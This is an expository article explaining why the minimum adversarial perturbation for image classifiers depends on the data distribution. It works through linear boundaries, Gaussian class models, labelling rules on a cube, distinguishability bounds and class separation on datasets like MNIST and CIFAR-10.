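# Why the size of an adversarial perturbation depends on the data distribution

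## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the distance to a decision boundary

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier change its label. A classifier is any function from inputs to labels, such as one that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns "whale" or "turtle". Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show a photograph that a neural network labels "whale". After they add a faint pattern to the pixels, the same network labels it "turtle".

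The smallest adversarial perturbation is much larger for some problems than for others, and two explanations are common. The first is high input dimension. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the argument is that in a space with that many dimensions, most points lie close to a boundary between labels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) review and test this argument in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The second explanation is a large number of classes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) hypothesize in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* that classifiers with fewer categories tend to be more robust. Yet problems with the same input dimension and number of classes can need perturbations that differ tenfold in size, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the primary cause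 is the distribution of the data.

### Norms, data and errors

The size of an adversarial perturbation is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The two norms can differ greatly for the same perturbation. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

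The data distribution is the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels from which training and test examples come. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, illustrates it with pandas and wombats. A photograph of a panda labelled "panda" is a sample from the distribution, but a square of pure noise is not. The panda photograph with adversarial noise added is not a sample either, because no camera took it, even though a person would still call it a panda. A perturbation can therefore move an input out of the region where the data lie, and the distribution does not define a label there.

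The Bayes classifier picks, at each input, the label that is most probable under the data distribution. No classifier has a lower error on unperturbed data. Suppose a face image is so blurred that 70% of the faces that produce such an image are smiling. The Bayes classifier answers "smiling" and is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest possible error for that image. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, fitted a probability model to each class of a set of celebrity photographs and sampled new faces from the models. They could then compute the Bayes classifier for the new faces.

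A classifier's clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong when an adversary may perturb each input by up to a budget ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites one method with over 99% accuracy on unperturbed images and another with 71% accuracy when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255. These figures correspond to a clean error below 1% and a robust error of 29%, but they come from two different networks.

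A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one label to another. If the whale photograph is gradually faded into its perturbed copy, the label flips to "turtle" at some point, and the image at that point lies on the boundary. The distance from an input to the boundary is the norm of the smallest perturbation that moves the input across it. Robust error depends on these distances. A correctly labelled image at distance 0.3 counts as an error at ε = 0.5 but not at ε = 0.2, because adversarial perturbations affect only the region within ε of the boundary, as *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) notes.

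A feature map is a function that takes raw inputs to the quantities a classifier uses to choose a label, and feature space is the space of those quantities. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2017) uses tiny square images, each with one bright line. In one class the line is vertical and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a, while in the other the line is horizontal and every pixel is darker by a. A classifier can separate the classes without error using either the sum of all pixels or the orientation of the line, but these two features lead to very different boundaries in pixel space.

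*Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) measures the distance to the decision boundary in feature space, using the difference between class scores. To convert that distance into the size of a perturbation in pixels, we need to know how fast the features change as the pixels change.

Definitions of an adversarial perturbation also vary somewhat. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three possible conditions: the classifier's label for the perturbed input differs from its label for the original, from the true label of the perturbed input, or from the true label of the original. These conditions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is small. They differ when the perturbation is large enough to change the true label, for example by turning a smiling face into one that no longer smiles, because the classifier is then correct to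 change its label. The distance to the decision boundary is based on the first condition, a change of prediction.

### The distance to a linear boundary

The simplest classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and picks one of two labels by the sign of w·x + b. Its boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0. A perturbation r brings x exactly onto that surface when w·(x + r) + b = 0, that is, when

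w·r = −(w·x + b).

The right-hand side is a given number. What remains is to find the smallest r that produces it, and here the norm matters.

For the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that |w·r| is at most ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, with equality when r runs parallel to w. So the shortest perturbation goes straight along w, and its length is

ℓ2 distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For the ℓ∞ norm, let t be the most that any coordinate may change. Coordinate i can then shift the sum by at most t|wᵢ|, and all coordinates together by t(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The bracket is the ℓ1 norm of w, so

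ℓ∞ distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

The perturbation that attains this moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. In general, for perturbations measured in the ℓp norm, the divisor is the dual norm of w, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this rule as a lemma.

For an "image" of two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.8), and a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the score w·x + b is 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3. The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 3/5 = 0.6, achieved by the perturbation (−0.36, −0.48). The ℓ1 norm of w is 7, so the ℓ∞ distance is 3/7, about 0.43, achieved by lowering both pixels by that amount. Each perturbation is the smallest possible in its own norm but slightly larger than necessary in the other: the first has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.48, and the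 second has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.61.

Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score from 3 to 30 but leaves both distances unchanged, so a high score is not evidence of a large distance.

A linear classifier with K classes computes a score f_k(x) for each class k, using a weight vector w_k, and returns the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score. The points where class k ties with the current class c form a hyperplane at ℓ2 distance |f_c(x) − f_k(x)| / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂ from x, and the distance to the boundary is the smallest of these distances over all other classes. The closest class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, if the second-place class trails by 2 points with a weight difference of norm 4, and the third-place class trails by 3 points with a weight difference of norm 10, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3,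 so the third-place class is closer.

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, and no simple formula gives the distance to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network near x by its linear approximation, step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeat from the new point until the label changes. The norm of the resulting perturbation is an upper bound on the distance from x to the boundary, and some attacks give tighter bounds than others. For GoogLeNet, an image network, their method's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the norm of the image, while those from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, averaged 4.7%. Comparing perturbation sizes between two datasets is therefore a poor way to compare distances to the boundary if the attack was weak on one of them.

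### Three distances for one dataset

The size of the perturbation needed to change a prediction can be measured for one trained model, for the Bayes classifier, or for the most robust classifier that is still accurate, and the results can differ greatly.

Richardson and Weiss measured the first two on the same synthetic faces, labelled "smiling" and "not smiling". Successful attacks had a mean ℓ2 norm of 3.14 against the Bayes classifier and 0.86 against a convolutional network. They also trained support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a boundary with a wide margin. The mean was 0.58 for a linear SVM and 2.23 for one with an RBF kernel, which allows curved boundaries. On these face images, perturbations with a mean norm below 1.5 were almost invisible, and those with a mean around 3 were clearly visible. Changing the Bayes classifier's label therefore took a visible change to the image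 on average, which attacks on the network alone would not have shown. The distribution affects a trained model only through the training sample, and the architecture and training procedure also affect where the boundary lies.

An image's distance to the Bayes classifier's decision boundary depends only on the data distribution, because the boundary lies where one class becomes more probable than the other. For the labels "male" and "female", Richardson and Weiss made a symmetric version of the distribution, in which the two classes had similar patterns of spread, and an asymmetric version, in which they did not. The mean adversarial perturbation against the Bayes classifier had a size of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one, although both versions had two classes and the same number of pixels per image.

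The Bayes classifier is not unique where no data lie, because neither label is more probable there and the boundary may run anywhere. For example, suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with positive points to the right of the origin and negative points to the left. A vertical boundary through the origin makes no errors, and a point one unit to the right is at distance 1 from it. The rule "positive if 0.1x₁ + x₂ > 0" also makes no errors, but its boundary lies almost along the data, and the same point is only about 0.1 away from it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives a construction of this kind, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that ordinary training by gradient descent can end at such a fragile optimum when the data fill only a few of the available dimensions.

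The largest distance that any accurate classifier could give depends on which classifiers are allowed. Accuracy has to be required because a classifier that returns the same label for every image has no boundary, and so an infinite distance. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, with 2 by 2 pixels and a brightness shift of a = 0.05, the linear classifier that sums the pixels has an ℓ2 distance of 0.1, and they prove that no error-free linear classifier does better. A quadratic classifier that reads the orientation of the line also makes no errors, and it has a distance of 0.71. It multiplies the two differences between diagonally opposite pixels, so a uniform change in brightness cancels out, and an attacker has to make two opposite pixels equal to reach the boundary.

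Limits that hold for all classifiers can only come from the data. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives lower bounds on robust error from the geometry of the class distributions, without assuming a particular classifier. The Bayes classifier does not necessarily reach the limit, because it minimises clean error rather than robust error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the classifier that minimises each error for two round Gaussian clouds. If the clouds are equally common, both classifiers have the same boundary, halfway between the centres, as long as ε is smaller than the distance from there to a centre. If one cloud holds only 10% of the data, the boundaries differ. With centres 4 standard deviations apart, the formulas put the Bayes boundary 0.55 standard deviations from the midpoint, towards the rarer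 cloud, and the boundary with the lowest robust error at ε = 1 is 1.10 from the midpoint in the same direction. This second boundary is further from the common class's centre, but its distance from the rare class's centre is 0.90 instead of 1.45.

Experiments on real images can at least bound the ceiling from above and below. Fawzi and colleagues scaled images of handwritten fours and fives to unit length and found that the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. A classifier that labels all of these images correctly cannot have a larger average distance to its decision boundary, since a perturbation can always turn an image into the nearest one of the other digit. A linear SVM with 7% test error had an average distance of 0.08, while their best SVM with an RBF kernel had 0.5% test error and an average distance of 0.32. The ceiling for this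 pair of digits is therefore between 0.32 and 0.72, if the attack found perturbations close to the true minimum.

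## Two-class examples with equal dimension and unequal perturbation sizes

If we choose the data distribution, we can calculate exactly how far the data lie from the Bayes classifier's boundary. Each example below compares two problems that have the same input dimension and two equally common classes. Most of the examples use Gaussian classes, for which one short calculation gives both the clean error and the distance to the boundary.

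### The Bayes classifier for two Gaussian classes

A Gaussian class is a cloud of points around a mean. Its covariance matrix Σ describes the size and shape of the cloud. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries describe how the coordinates vary together. In the examples here, the off-diagonal entries are all zero, so the coordinates vary independently. For example, diag(1, 4) is the matrix with variances 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

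Suppose the positive class has mean μ, the negative class has mean −μ, and both have covariance Σ. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, study this model. With equally common classes, the Bayes classifier picks the class with the higher probability density at x. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

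½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The terms that are quadratic in x cancel because both classes have the same covariance. The Bayes classifier is therefore linear, with b = 0 and

w = Σ⁻¹μ.

When the coordinates are independent, each coordinate's weight is its entry in μ divided by its variance. A coordinate gets a large weight if its mean differs a lot between the classes or if it varies little within a class.

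For examples of the positive class, the score w·x has mean and variance both equal to D² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Dividing the score by ‖w‖₂ gives the signed ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which is negative for examples on the wrong side. This distance has mean D²/‖w‖₂ and standard deviation D/‖w‖₂.

The mean is D standard deviations from the boundary, so the clean error is Φ(−D), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The clean error depends only on D, but the distance to the boundary also depends on ‖w‖₂, so two problems can have the same clean error and very different distances.

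### The distance between the means

Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates and Σ is the identity matrix, so each coordinate has variance 1. Then w equals μ, and D is the length of μ. The mean distance to the boundary is ‖μ‖₂²/‖μ‖₂ = ‖μ‖₂, so it is 3 if μ has length 3 and 12 if μ has length 12. The standard deviation of the distance is 1 in both cases. About 95% of examples therefore lie between 1 and 5 from the boundary when μ has length 3, and between 10 and 14 when it has length 12. An adversary with a budget of ε = 2 raises the error from 0.13% to 16% when μ has length 3, but the error at this budget is still below 10⁻²³ when μ has length 12.

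A different classifier would not help. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that for round Gaussian classes like these, the classifiers with the lowest ℓ2 robust error are linear, so a curved boundary has no advantage. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. In the notation used here it is

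Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖₂, which is half the distance between the two means, the robust error is 50% and the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

The dimension does not appear in this formula. If we add 9,900 noise coordinates with mean zero in both classes, the Bayes classifier gives them zero weight, so every example's distance to the boundary stays the same. With μ of length 3, two examples from opposite classes are typically about 15 apart in 100 dimensions and about 141 apart in 10,000, but the boundary is still 3 away on average. A classifier trained on a small sample would give the noise coordinates some weight by chance, which would shorten the distances to its boundary, but this effect comes from the sample rather than the distribution.

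The problem with the longer μ is also easier, since its clean error is almost zero. We can make the clean errors equal by raising the standard deviation of every coordinate from 1 to 4 when μ has length 12. D is then 12/4 = 3, so the clean error is 0.13% in both problems, while the mean distances are still 3 and 12. This is the same as multiplying all the inputs of the smaller problem by four. The size of a perturbation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data. Pixel values have a fixed range, so faint images and high-contrast versions of them are different distributions, and they can need perturbations of different sizes.

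### The shape of the spread

The distance can also change while the means stay fixed. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the class means are ±(1, 0.1). A round distribution with covariance diag(0.01, 0.01) has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both coordinates. A flat distribution with covariance diag(1, 0.0001) has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second.

For the round distribution:

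- w = (1/0.01, 0.1/0.01) = (100, 10), with length 100.5
- D² = 100 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 101
- mean distance = 101/100.5 = 1.005

For the flat distribution:

- w = (1/1, 0.1/0.0001) = (1, 1000), with length 1000.0
- D² = 1 × 1 + 1000 × 0.1 = 101
- mean distance = 101/1000 = 0.101

The two distributions have the same means and the same Bayes classifier accuracy, Φ(√101), which corresponds to less than one error in 10²³ examples. But the perturbations required to change the classification are only a tenth as large for the flat distribution. From the positive mean, the smallest perturbation for the round distribution is (−1, −0.1), which reaches the midpoint between the classes. For the flat distribution, it is about (−0.0001, −0.101), which barely changes the first coordinate.

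A change of coordinates explains the factor of ten. Replacing each example (x₁, x₂) from the round distribution with (10x₂, 0.1x₁) gives the flat distribution. The means don't change, because (1, 0.1) maps to itself. The map loses no information, so the clean error cannot change either. But most of the information about the class was in x₁, which the map shrinks tenfold and places in the second coordinate, so an adversary needs to change that coordinate only a tenth as much as it had to change x₁.

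D is the Mahalanobis distance from a class mean to the midpoint. Mahalanobis distance measures length in units of the data's standard deviation in each direction, so both perturbations have the same Mahalanobis length, about ten standard deviations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes vulnerability in a Gaussian model to a misalignment between the Mahalanobis distance and the ℓ2 norm. The misalignment is severe in the flat distribution, because a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate is tiny in the ℓ2 norm but is ten times that coordinate's standard deviation. A neural network that relies on useful features with very little variance is vulnerable in the same way.

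Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the classifier with the lowest robust error under ℓ∞ perturbations, which lets us check whether another classifier could do better on the flat distribution. An adversary with budget ε can shift every positive example by the same vector, which shifts the class mean, and can shift the negative class the opposite way. The best defence is the Bayes classifier for the two shifted means that are hardest to tell apart. When the coordinates are independent, the adversary produces these means by shrinking each entry of μ by ε, or to zero if the entry is smaller than ε.

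At ε = 0.2, the mean (1, 0.1) shrinks to (0.8, 0), so the most robust classifier ignores the second coordinate. For the round distribution, D is 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the robust error is below 10⁻¹⁵. For the flat distribution, D is 0.8/1 = 0.8, and the robust error is 21%. Even without an adversary, this classifier gets 16% of the flat distribution's examples wrong, because the first coordinate varies so much. So no classifier for the flat distribution can be both accurate and robust, while one for the round distribution can.

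At smaller budgets the conflict almost disappears. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, the extra clean error of the most robust classifier is at most proportional to ε². For the flat distribution their condition holds up to about ε = 0.05, where the most robust classifier still uses the second coordinate and has a robust error below one in a million. The conflict becomes serious as ε approaches 0.1, the size of the second entry of μ. At ε = 0.1 the lowest possible robust error is 18%.

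### The direction of the difference between the means

The size of a perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm depends on the direction of μ as well as its length. The earlier example, with 100 coordinates of variance 1 and a mean of length 3, allows different choices of μ. In one problem, μ is (3, 0, …, 0), so only the first coordinate differs between the classes. In the other, every entry of μ is 0.3, which gives the same length because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. Each distribution is a rotation of the other, so both problems have a clean error of 0.13% and a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.

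The ℓ∞ distance to a linear boundary is calculated with ‖w‖₁ in place of ‖w‖₂, so its mean is D²/‖w‖₁. Here D² is 9 and w equals μ. When the difference is in one coordinate, ‖w‖₁ is 3 and the mean ℓ∞ distance is 9/3 = 3. When the difference is spread over all 100 coordinates, ‖w‖₁ is 30 and the mean ℓ∞ distance is 9/30 = 0.3. The distance is smaller in the second case because the adversary can change each of the 100 coordinates by 0.3 and the effects add up. In the first case, changing the other 99 coordinates has no effect because their weights are zero.

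With perturbations of size up to ε = 0.2, the robust error is 0.26% when the difference is in one coordinate and 16% when it is spread out. No other classifier has a lower robust error on either problem. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that, for independent coordinates, the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one if all the non-zero entries of μ have the same size and ε does not exceed it. Both problems meet this condition, although the paper notes that real data are very unlikely to.

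If we break the symmetry, the Bayes classifier can be far less robust than the most robust one. Let the first entry of μ be 3 and the other 99 entries be 0.3 each. The Bayes classifier uses all the coordinates and has a clean error of about 0.001%, compared with 0.13% for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. But since ‖μ‖₂² is 17.91 and ‖μ‖₁ is 32.7, the Bayes classifier's mean ℓ∞ distance is only 0.55, compared with 3 for the single-coordinate classifier. At ε = 0.55, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 51%, compared with 0.7% for the single-coordinate classifier.

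*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves a more general result of this kind. The classes are Gaussian, and their means are far apart within a low-dimensional subspace but differ only slightly in each of many coordinates outside it. The Bayes classifier then has a robust error close to one half, while a classifier that first projects the input onto the subspace has a low robust error.

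### A cube with two labelling rules

The next example has no Gaussian clouds and no gap between the classes. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) first observe that a one-to-one map of the inputs cannot change the lowest possible clean error, because a classifier can undo the map before assigning a label. But the map can change the lowest possible robust error, because it can stretch or shrink distances.

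The example uses inputs spread uniformly over the cube [0, 1]^d, so the d coordinates are independent. One rule labels an input positive if its first coordinate is above 1/2, and the other labels it positive if the sum of its coordinates is above d/2. In both problems, a classifier that applies the labeling rule has zero clean error.

Under the first-coordinate rule, the boundary is the plane x₁ = 1/2 (misprinted in the paper as x₁ = 0). An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the label of every input whose first coordinate is within ε of 1/2. Those inputs fill a slab of width 2ε, so the robust error is 2ε.

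Under the sum rule, the adversary can move all the coordinates in the same direction, which changes the sum by as much as dε. The attack succeeds if the average of the coordinates is within ε of 1/2. In high dimensions the average is nearly always very close to 1/2, since high and low coordinates largely cancel out. Ding and colleagues turn this into a bound using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. They find that the robust error is at least

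1 − 1/(4dε²).

With d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and ε = 0.05, the robust error is 10% under the first-coordinate rule and at least 1 − 1/7.84, or about 87%, under the sum rule. The true error under the sum rule is higher, because the proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each coordinate, and the variance of a uniform coordinate is only 1/12. With the correct variance, the same argument gives a lower bound of about 96%. A normal approximation gives a more precise estimate. The average of 784 coordinates has a standard deviation of about 0.0103, so ε = 0.05 is nearly five standard deviations, and only about one input in a million stays correctly classified under every perturbation of that size.

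This gap depends on the norm. The mean ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 0.25 under the first-coordinate rule, because the first coordinate is on average 0.25 away from 1/2. Under the sum rule, the signed ℓ2 distance is the sum minus d/2, divided by √d. Its standard deviation is √(1/12), or about 0.29, in every dimension, and its mean absolute value is about 0.23.

| With d = 784 | First-coordinate rule | Sum rule |
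|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ℓ2 distance | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| ℓ2 robust error at ε = 0.05 | 10% | 14% |
| Mean ℓ∞ distance | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| ℓ∞ robust error at ε = 0.05 | 10% | over 99.99% |

A change of 0.05 in all 784 coordinates has an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, about six times the mean ℓ2 distance to the boundary under the sum rule. Under that rule, the changes in all the coordinates can combine to move an input across the boundary, whereas under the first-coordinate rule only the change in the first coordinate matters. As the dimension d grows, the mean ℓ∞ distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d under the sum rule but stays at 0.25 under the first-coordinate rule.

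Whether the two problems differ in robustness depends on which perturbations count as small. Fawzi and colleagues argue that no norm suits every task. They think the ℓ∞ norm is probably the better choice for images that are almost purely black and white, but they also construct pictures of a basketball and a football that differ by at most 0.11 at any pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.11 would let an adversary turn one ball into the other.

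One suggested way to compare the two norms is to use budgets that allow equal volumes of perturbations. In high dimensions, this makes the ℓ2 budget about 0.48√d times the ℓ∞ budget. For the cube with d = 784 and ε = 0.05, the ℓ2 budget is 0.68. At that budget, the first-coordinate rule fails on every input, because no point in the cube is more than 0.5 from the rule's decision boundary. The sum rule fails on about 98% of inputs. The first-coordinate rule's advantage is therefore specific to ℓ∞ perturbations.

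### Distinguishability

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, give a general limit on the average distance to the boundary. It depends on a property of the data that they call distinguishability, and on how often the classifier errs. For linear classifiers, distinguishability is the distance between the means of the two classes. If the classes are equally common, with means m₊ and m₋, the limit is

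average ℓ2 distance ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 4MR,

where R is the clean error and M is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the data.

When there are no errors, every positive example has a positive score and every negative example has a negative one, so the average distance is half the difference between the average scores of the two classes, divided by ‖w‖₂. That equals ½w·(m₊ − m₋)/‖w‖₂, which is at most ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The term with R accounts for how much errors can increase the average distance.

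The same argument works for the ℓ∞ norm, with the largest entry of ½(m₊ − m₋) in place of its length. This is why the ℓ∞ distances in the Gaussian problems above, 3 and 0.3, equal the largest entries of μ. In the cube, half the difference between the class means is 0.25 in the first coordinate under the first-coordinate rule and about 0.008 in every coordinate under the sum rule.

However, distinguishability only gives an upper limit on the mean distance. The round and flat Gaussian distributions have the same means, so the limit is 1.005 for both. The Bayes classifier reaches this limit for the round distribution, but its mean distance for the flat one is only 0.101. To predict the distance, we also need to know how the data spread around their means. In their image experiments, Ding and colleagues also found datasets with equal distances between classes but unequal robustness.

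For a linear classifier, a small distance between the means rules out robustness even if the classes look very different. In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, the vertical line in a positive image can be in any column, and the horizontal line in a negative image can be in any row. Averaging all the images in either class spreads the line evenly over the whole square, so the two average images differ only in brightness, by 2a at each of the d pixels, where a is the small amount added to one class and subtracted from the other. Half the distance between the means, which limits the classifier's robustness, is therefore a√d, and the classifier that sums the pixels reaches this limit. If a is 0.1/√d, the limit is 0.1 whatever the size of the image. The amount of random noise needed to change the label, however, grows with the dimension, and for images of 2,500 pixels it is at least 15 times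 as large as the adversarial perturbation.

The orientation of the line is visible in the second moments, which are the averages of the products xᵢxⱼ for each pair of pixels. Two pixels in the same column are often bright together in the positive class, and two pixels in the same row are often bright together in the negative class. A quadratic classifier can use these products. Fawzi and colleagues consider classifiers that return the sign of xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A, and collect the second moments of the two classes in matrices C₊ and C₋. Their measure of distinguishability for quadratic classifiers is ‖C₊ − C₋‖\_\*, the nuclear norm of the difference, which is the sum of its singular values. If the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors, the limit is

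average ℓ2 distance ≤ √(2K‖C₊ − C₋‖\_\*).

The constant K is at least 1, and it limits how much the largest positive and negative eigenvalues of A may differ in size.

For line images of 2 by 2 pixels, the nuclear norm is 2 + 8a. The 8a comes from the difference in brightness and the 2 from the orientation of the line, so the 2 remains when the brightness difference vanishes. With a = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is about 2.2. The quadratic classifier, which uses the orientation, has a distance of 0.71 for every a, while the linear classifier's distance drops from 0.1 to 0.01 when a falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

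Fawzi and colleagues also measured distinguishability on real images, scaled to unit length. Half the distance between the class means was 0.14 for handwritten fours and fives and 0.06 for photographs of airplanes and cars. The limit for quadratic classifiers was 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. The trained classifiers' average distances were also smaller for the photographs than for the digits, at 0.04 compared with 0.08 for the linear SVM and 0.03 compared with 0.19 for an SVM with a quadratic kernel.

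These measurements agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. The linear SVM misclassified 14.5% of the training photographs, and with M = 1 those errors add 0.58 to its limit, compared with 0.06 from the means. The quadratic limits are also too high to be informative. The average distance from a photograph to the nearest one of the other class was 0.39, so if a classifier labels every photograph correctly, their average distance to its decision boundary can be at most 0.39, well below the limit of 0.87.

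## How far apart the classes lie, and the largest perturbation a classifier can withstand

If a photograph of an airplane lies at distance 0.39 from a photograph of a car, any classifier that labels both correctly has a decision boundary within 0.195 of at least one of them. The midpoint between the photographs is 0.195 from each and can have only one label, so its label differs from that of at least one photograph.

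The same argument applies to any pair of examples with different labels, and the closest pair gives the tightest limit. The distance between that pair is called the class separation. If it is 2r, no classifier can withstand all perturbations of size r on every example, but there is always one that withstands every perturbation smaller than r.

### The nearest-example classifier

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this with a simple classifier. It computes the distance from an input to the nearest example of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. An example here is any input the data distribution can produce, not just a training image.

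To see why this works, take an example x of class A and a perturbation δ with norm less than r.

- Since x is itself an example of class A, the distance from x + δ to the nearest example of class A is at most ‖δ‖, which is less than r.
- Every example z of another class is at least 2r from x. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x + δ to z is at least 2r − ‖δ‖, which is more than r.

Class A is therefore still the nearest class, and the label does not change. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any norm, any input dimension and any number of classes.

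For example, suppose class A has examples at 0 and 1 on a line, and class B has one example at 3. The class separation is 2, so r is 1, and the nearest-example classifier puts its boundary at 2. The example at 1 is 1 away from the boundary, and the example at 0 is 2 away. Class separation limits the perturbation size that the closest pair can withstand, but other examples can withstand larger perturbations.

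The proof also applies to one example at a time. If the nearest example of another class is at distance s, the nearest-example classifier withstands every perturbation smaller than s/2. For the handwritten fours and fives in the first section, s averaged 0.72, so the smallest perturbation that changes this classifier's answer averages at least 0.36. This raises the lower limit on the ceiling for those images from 0.32 to 0.36, and the new limit doesn't depend on how good any attack was.

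### Separations measured on image datasets

Yang and colleagues measured class separation in the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some categories of the ImageNet photograph collection into nine classes. The table compares the separations with the attack budgets researchers typically used at the time.

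| Dataset | Separation within training set | Separation between test and training sets | Ceiling r from training set | Attack budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The ceiling exceeds the attack budget in every case, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, but the classes in CIFAR-10 are more than twice as far apart.

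These figures exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels. One picture appears twice in the SVHN training set, once labelled "1" and once "5", and three Restricted ImageNet photographs appear both as a cat and as a dog. Including these duplicates would reduce the class separation of both datasets to zero, so a single labelling mistake among SVHN's 73,257 training images can determine the result.

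Averages are less fragile than minimums, but they can rank datasets differently. CIFAR-10 has a larger minimum separation than Restricted ImageNet, but its average distance from a training image to the nearest image of another class is slightly smaller (0.479 compared with 0.492). *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on data and robustness and concludes that a large separation favours robustness, but that there is no standard way to measure separation on a real dataset.

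As a control, Yang and colleagues also assigned the labels at random. The minimum separation of the MNIST training set fell from 0.737 to 0.231, so the digit classes are further apart than arbitrary groups of images. For CIFAR-10 the minimum fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Most of the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 classes arises because any two photographs differ a lot at some pixel. Even with random labels, the minimum separation of 0.125 is twice the 0.062 needed for an attack budget of 0.031. So a perfectly robust classifier exists for randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images too, although nobody could predict such labels for new images.

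### Rounding binary pixels

Suppose every pixel is either 0 or 1. Two different images then differ by 1 at some pixel, so their ℓ∞ distance is exactly 1, and the ceiling r is 1/2 however we assign images to classes.

A classifier can reach this ceiling without storing any examples. It rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 and then applies any classifier for binary images. Rounding removes every change smaller than 1/2, so the robust error equals the clean error for all ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the adversary can set every pixel to 0.5, which makes all images identical.

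The number of pixels and classes makes no difference. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ binary images of 28 by 28 pixels, and rounding would protect all of them even if each had its own class.

Robust error can depend heavily on the data distribution. In the cube example with the sum rule, where 784 coordinates are spread uniformly over [0, 1], the robust error at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 was over 99.99%. If each coordinate is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the labelling rule stays the same, a classifier that rounds each coordinate before applying the rule has a robust error of zero at the same budget.

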